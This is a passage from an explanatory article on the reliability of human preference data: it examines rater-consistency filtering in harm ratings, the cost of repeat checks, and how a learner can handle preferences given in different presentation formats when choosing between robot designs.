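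They then drew samples of five raters and labelled a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. On the consistency measure, someone who gives a mild question about self-harm a 10 and a dangerous one a 95 tends to look less consistent than someone who gives both a 90, so some of the raters who failed the filter may have been making finer distinctions. The raters who failed also gave ratings 13 points lower on average, so removing them would flip some labels even if every rating were perfectly stable.

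It is also unclear what the headline figure of 18.6% counts. In their appendix, 17 labels flipped when they used only the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 flipped with only the less consistent half. The figure could be the 17 flips from the first filter out of about 91 prompts, or all 28 flips from both filters out of about 150. They report no comparison with a random half of the raters, which might also have flipped some labels.

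Ghafouri and colleagues think it can be reasonable to train on some unstable answers. If a rater prefers one reply in 75% of contexts, for example, they count that as a weak preference. They want to separate weak preferences from answers with no preference behind them, and from answers that depend on features a model shouldn't learn, such as wording or order. They leave open whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model.

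Other evidence suggests that differences between raters often carry information. *PluriHarms* (2026), the paper that introduced the harm ratings, reports that models adapted to individual raters predicted their judgements better than models built on consensus, which would be impossible if the differences were only noise. But a rater can answer predictably and still misread the question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", which no consistency check would catch.

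Checking for noise is fairly cheap. For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% of a 10,000-rating job at 50 cents a rating adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They consider 15 to 20 repeats enough to judge one rater. That seems optimistic, because a rater who gives the same answer to 80% of repeated items in the long run could easily score anywhere from 60% to 100% on 20 repeats.

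### What a learner can do

If the formats differ only in noise, the learner can estimate one set of weights and a separate m for each format. Noisy clips then count for less than clear tables, without distorting k. If the exchange rates differ, the learner needs separate weights for each format, which requires a lot of data. Five objectives in four formats need 20 weights instead of 5, and a user who gives 40 answers supplies only 10 per format. The designer must still decide which format's weights to use when choosing the robot.

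Another approach is to show each pair in two formats and ask again when the answers disagree. The user can then explain what the clip revealed or what the table made them notice, which the learner could never infer from the choices. But noise would trigger many of these follow-up questions. A user with k = 2 and m = 1 would give different answers about A and B 39% of the time, even if the format had no effect. The extra questions also take time, and some users may settle on an answer just to look consistent.

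A learner can also report a range of exchange rates. If the table implies a k of 2 and the clips imply 2.8, A is the better choice either way, and the designer can ignore the disagreement. If the clips instead imply 4, the range includes the break-even value of 3, and the learner can't recommend either robot without further help. The range covers only the formats the designer tried, so a written account might imply a value outside it.

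The easiest option is to use one format throughout and record which one. This needs no extra answers and makes results comparable over time, but any effect of the format on k becomes part of every estimate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) raise the same worry about stress at work in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They hypothesize that stress could push many raters in one direction, in which case its effect would not average out, just as a consistent slant in written summaries would not. They have not yet tested this on raters.

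They also note that preference datasets usually record the prompt, the replies and the rater's choice, but seldom the conditions in which the rater worked. For robots, it would be useful to record the units, the range of each axis, the order of the options, the rule for selecting clips and the exact question. Another team could then repeat the questions with a single change. The designer could also collect 900 answers from people shown the table and 100 from people shown clips, assigning the format at random. This would add little to the cost, but with so few clip answers, the comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more between the formats.
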